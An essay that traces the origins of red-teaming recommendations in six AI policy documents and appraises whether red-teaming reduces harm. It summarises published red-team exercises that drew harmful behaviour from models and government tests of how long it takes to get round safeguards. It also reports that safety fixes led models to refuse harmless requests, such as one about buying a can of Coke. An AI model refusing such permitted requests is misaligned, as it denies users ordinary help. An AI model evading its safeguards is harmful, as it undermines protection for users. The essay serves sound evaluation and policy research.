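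A testable claim has to specify one version of red-teaming. For example, specialists might spend four weeks trying to make each new general-purpose language model fail, and the developer would fix what they find. The claim would be that fewer people are harmed through the model in its first year than if the developer had run only its usual automated tests. The four weeks come from the EU code, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The comparison is with automated testing because few developers would release an untested model, and comparing red-teaming with no testing would make it look more effective than it is.

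A second, easier question is whether the specialists find serious flaws that the automated tests miss. Nearly all the existing evidence is about flaws found, which are a surrogate outcome.

### What the six documents cite

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, the first being to red-team their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says "robust red-teaming" is essential for building successful products, for public confidence, and for guarding against threats to national security. Only the third reason is about harm, and the document cites no study for any of them. It also describes evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The companies also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, since some might remain even after thorough red-teaming.

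| Document | How red-teaming appears | What the document cites for it | Type of root |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | A commitment | Nothing | Argument |
| UK Government paper, October 2023 | A process to use throughout a model's life | A report on auditing algorithms | Argument |
| G7 code, October 2023 | An example of a testing method | Nothing | Argument, from the White House text |
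| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | One of the "current best practices" | Nothing | Argument, from the White House text |
| NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | A way to gather feedback before release | A US executive order and a critical review | Authority |
| EU code, July 2025 | One of eight example methods | The AI Act | Authority |

The UK Government's paper has seven footnotes, and only one in the section on red-teaming leads to an outside source. That footnote properly supports a remark that the market for third-party audits is young, but it is not evidence for red-teaming. The government supports red-teaming by arguing that testers who take an adversary's point of view can learn how someone might misuse the system. It adds that it is unclear "how reliable or predictive current evaluation methods are".

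NIST's profile applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. Its passage on red-teaming links to only two documents. One is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required NIST to develop standards for "extensive red-team testing", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). NIST therefore had to cover red-teaming whatever its staff thought of it, so its inclusion is almost no evidence that red-teaming works.

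The other link leads to a paper in which Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety without much protection. NIST does not present the paper as proof that red-teaming works, and it warns that current tests before release "may be inadequate". But someone who counted the link as support without opening it would mistake a critical paper for a supporting one. Feffer and colleagues in turn cite the 2023 survey in which 98% of experts agreed that developers should commission outside red teams, so following two links from NIST's advice leads to a survey of opinion.

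The EU code's provisions on red-teaming refer to the AI Act, which is the legal basis for requiring companies to evaluate their models but not evidence that red-teaming is a good way to do it. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. Under that definition, red-teaming could become best practice because enough companies used it. But the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect how models behave outside the test. If companies comply, they may produce better evidence on red-teaming than the drafters had.

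AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, has an unofficial copy of the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The copy contains no citations, but AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes. The table's entry of "nothing" for these commitments is therefore provisional until it is checked against the official text.

In July 2023 the White House described red-teaming as an open area of inquiry, and ten months later the Seoul commitments listed it among "current best practices". Neither document cites a study that would explain the change. The change resembles how a suggestion became a fact in the muscle disease papers, although "best practice" may mean only that the leading companies do it.

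### How many lineages there are

Publication dates alone do not show who influenced whom. The UK published its paper on 27 October 2023, and the G7 code and the US executive order both followed on 30 October, so their drafters must have been working at the same time. A date in a secondary source can also mislead. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that G7 ministers endorsed the wider framework containing the code on 1 December, and someone who used that date for the code would place it a month too late.

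The wording is stronger evidence that one text drew on the other. In the White House's list of risks that red teams should look for, the item on cyber capabilities is 38 words long. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats 37 of them in the same order, including the remark that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The drafters changed "aid" to "enable" and put "offensive" at the front. Two groups are very unlikely to write the same sentence by chance. Inflection AI had signed the July commitments, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* confirms the connection by describing the code as building on them.

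The G7 drafters added nuclear risks, disinformation and events that could set off a chain reaction to what they copied, so they had evidently thought about which dangers to test for. But the additions do not show that they had examined whether testing reduces those dangers.

The list of best practices in the Seoul commitments covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. The two texts share no long passage, but eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Even though some orders are more natural than others, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This part of the Seoul text almost certainly comes from the White House commitments, although the rest, on risk thresholds, resembles the companies' own frameworks.

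A text search can easily miss a connection between documents. NIST's definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in the executive order, but the longest phrase they share is only nine words, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with". A search for ten-word phrases would find nothing, but the link to the order reveals the connection. The order came from the same White House as the July commitments, so NIST's profile belongs to a branch of the same lineage.

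In the UK paper, red-teaming is one of the processes that came from the companies' July commitments, so five of the six documents share a lineage. The EU code is at least partly separate. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and its provisions on red-teaming do not repeat the White House wording. But the drafters presumably knew the earlier documents, so the code is probably not fully independent. Other documents also derive from the code, such as the template from METR (2025).

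More signatories do not mean that a practice has more independent origins. In September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) offered the same red-teaming commitment to a second group of companies, mainly changing its scope from models more powerful than any yet released to models more powerful than the company's own best. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, without any new evidence about the practices.

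The practice is older than the White House text. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported in July 2023 that most of the companies already did internal red-teaming. The new commitment was that all of them would let outside experts test their systems before release. So the White House partly wrote down what companies were doing, other governments repeated it, and many of the same companies promised it again at Seoul. The companies may have had good reasons to start red-teaming, but a reader can't find those reasons by following the documents' citations.

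### What red-teaming exercises have found

The study by Feffer and colleagues is the most useful evidence in this trace, though it is now dated. It examines six exercises made public by the start of 2024. The systems tested included Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth case was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where visitors tested various models.

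Each of the six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That is a good reason to use red-teaming alongside benchmarks. It is weaker evidence of how often red-teaming succeeds, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and companies choose what to report.

None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. This might be reasonable if the developers fixed the flaws, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether that happened. They suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team willing to recommend it usually lacks the power to block one.

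The exercises also missed whole areas of risk. When testers had little time, some kept returning to the same kind of flaw because it was quick to find, so a long list of flaws can come from a narrow search. A developer who fixed every flaw on the list might have learned nothing about a danger that takes a week to find.

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related methods. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as violent images, and 19 only with outputs that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. This research shows many ways models fail, but not whether fewer people come to harm after a red team has tested a model.

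Fixing flaws can have side effects, too. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which attempts to make models safer led them to refuse harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. None of the six guidance documents cites a study that compares this side effect with the benefits of red-teaming.

Newer work covers far more systems but leaves the same gap. In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. Testing on that scale is strong evidence that red teams find real flaws. But Microsoft had no comparison group of untested products, so its account cannot show how much harm the testing prevented.

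OpenAI's white paper on outside red-teaming, by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), lists five benefits: discovering new risks, finding gaps in safeguards, improving existing measurements, creating new ones, and increasing public trust in risk assessments. The first four could help reduce harm if someone acts on the results. Public trust benefits OpenAI whether or not the model is safe, and a company that red-teamed mainly to gain trust would do so even if the practice prevented no harm.

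The strongest newer evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers needed about 40 times as long to get round the safeguards of a newer generation of models as those of an older one. Developers had probably used earlier test results to improve the safeguards, but they had also improved their methods in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from red-teaming.

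### From finding flaws to preventing harm

Whether red-teaming prevents harm depends a good deal on who would otherwise find the flaws. Suppose a model has 100 flaws. A red team finds 30, the developer tries to fix 20 of those, and 15 of the fixes last. The model still has 85 flaws, so an attacker who needs only one is hardly worse off.

The same work might do much more to prevent accidents. If ordinary users ran into those 15 flaws more often than any others, fixing them might prevent 60% of accidental harm. So the best red team for preventing accidents may not be the best one for stopping attackers. NIST's suggestion to recruit members of the public for some exercises and specialists for others makes sense for this reason, but NIST does not cite a comparison of the two groups' results.

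Developers could also estimate how much their red teams miss. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 flaws are also 30% of all the flaws in the model, the model has about 100. Together the teams have found 58, so both have missed about 42.

Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the two teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams look for the easy flaws, as the testers short of time did, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Even so, a developer would learn more from the estimate than from a list of flaws alone.

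To measure harm, a company could fix minor flaws at different times in different regions, choosing the order at random, and compare how many users complained. It could not ethically delay fixing a flaw that might help someone build a weapon, so the evidence for such flaws will probably stay indirect.

The certainty ratings below borrow GRADE's four levels. They are provisional judgements about the evidence in this trace, not the verdict of a panel.

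| Claim | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams find real flaws | Six published cases, Microsoft's account and government tests | High |
| They find serious flaws that automated tests miss | The same six cases, without a controlled comparison | Low |
| Developers fix the flaws and the fixes last | Incomplete company reports, and safeguards that take longer to defeat | Low |
| Fewer people come to harm | No comparative study found | Very low |

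The first rating is high because a red team that gets a model to misbehave has shown, without needing a control group, that the model can misbehave. Certainty falls with each further step towards harm, and a single rating for red-teaming would hide that difference.

On this evidence, it seems right for a guideline to make a conditional recommendation that most developers red-team a model before release if the likely flaws are serious enough to justify the cost. Feffer and colleagues found that the full cost was not disclosed in any of their six cases, so each developer would have to estimate its own. Testers should also report a serious flaw to someone with the authority to fix it or stop the release, and this advice is obvious enough to count as a good practice statement.

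A clean result from a red team is not enough to justify releasing a dangerous model.

The last step is to estimate how much the six documents add to the evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds that red-teaming reduces harm and gives each recommendation a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating the six documents as independent gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. Counting them as two lineages gives 4 to 1, or 80%. The 80% is probably still too high, because a body writing guidance in these years would have looked careless leaving out red-teaming. With a ratio of 1.2 for each lineage, the probability is 59%.

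These figures cover only the recommendations. A reader would still need to add what the exercises found without counting the companies' experience twice. That could happen because some of the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied took place before July 2023, and the companies that ran them then signed the White House commitments.

### Evidence that companies do not publish

Developers know much more about red-teaming than they disclose. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases Feffer and colleagues examined, although one company released a set of 38,961 attempted attacks. Secrecy is often reasonable, because a detailed account of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker.

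AI developers still differ in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose about outside testing of their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that several companies had not released a safety framework and that many of the documents developers publish about their models included no safety evaluations.

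A company might announce that its private data show red-teaming works. If it would have praised red-teaming whatever the data showed, its announcement is not evidence that the practice works. In step 5, the safest label for this claim is "argument", with a note that data may exist.

A company's claim about its red teaming would be much more useful if the company also published how many serious flaws the red team found, how many it fixed before release, and how many were discovered later by users or outsiders. None of these numbers would help an attacker. The third is the most informative because it counts flaws the red team missed. But it also depends on how many people use the model and how hard they look for flaws, so a company with few users could have a low number without having a good red team.

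Regulators may be able to see more than the public. Under the EU code, companies give the European AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and at least five examples from each evaluation, chosen at random so that companies can't show only their best ones. If the AI Office compared reports across companies and published the totals, outsiders could learn from the data without seeing any company's secrets.

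Some evidence is never written down, so a procedure based on documents will miss it. An experienced tester may sense that a model is fragile without being able to explain why, much as a mechanic can hear that an engine is about to fail. Such tacit knowledge can be real, but a tester's confidence is not enough to show that it exists.

One way to check testers' judgement is to ask each of them, before release, to estimate the chance that users will report a serious flaw of a particular kind within six months. If their estimates are more accurate than those from automated tests, their judgement deserves weight even when they can't explain it. If not, they may still be good at finding flaws, but their sense of how safe a model is deserves little weight.

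### When two people reach different answers

Two careful people could trace red-teaming and classify its sources differently. The White House text states reasons for red-teaming but does not explain them, so one person might label it an argument and another might label it authority, since its influence came from who published it. NIST's profile could belong to the White House lineage because of the executive order, or form a third lineage because NIST wrote most of the text itself.

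At least two people should therefore classify the documents separately before comparing their labels. Suppose they label 40 root sources and agree on 30 of them, or 75%. If they would agree on 30% by chance, given how often each person uses each label, Cohen's kappa is (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.64, which means they achieved about 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A much lower figure would suggest that the labels are too vague to use.

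Two raters can make the same mistakes, as happened with the states' school guidance, so high agreement between them does not show that they are right. It helps to include someone who doubts the practice, because that person has a reason to read the cited sources that others take for granted.

The raters should also check which disagreements affect the answer. It makes no difference whether they classify the White House text as argument or authority, because neither is evidence of reduced harm. Whether they count NIST as a third lineage matters a little. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each lineage, counting it raises the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, and the probability from 80% to 89%. The raters could publish both figures instead of having to agree on one.

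Tracing a recommendation fully takes a long time. If each trace took two working days, one person would need more than two years to trace all 258 recommendations in CSET's merged list. An organisation would do better to start with the few practices whose failure would change an important decision, such as whether to release a model.

Organisations could also share their traces, since many rely on the same practices. They would then share any mistakes too, so a new team should occasionally repeat a trace without looking at the first one.
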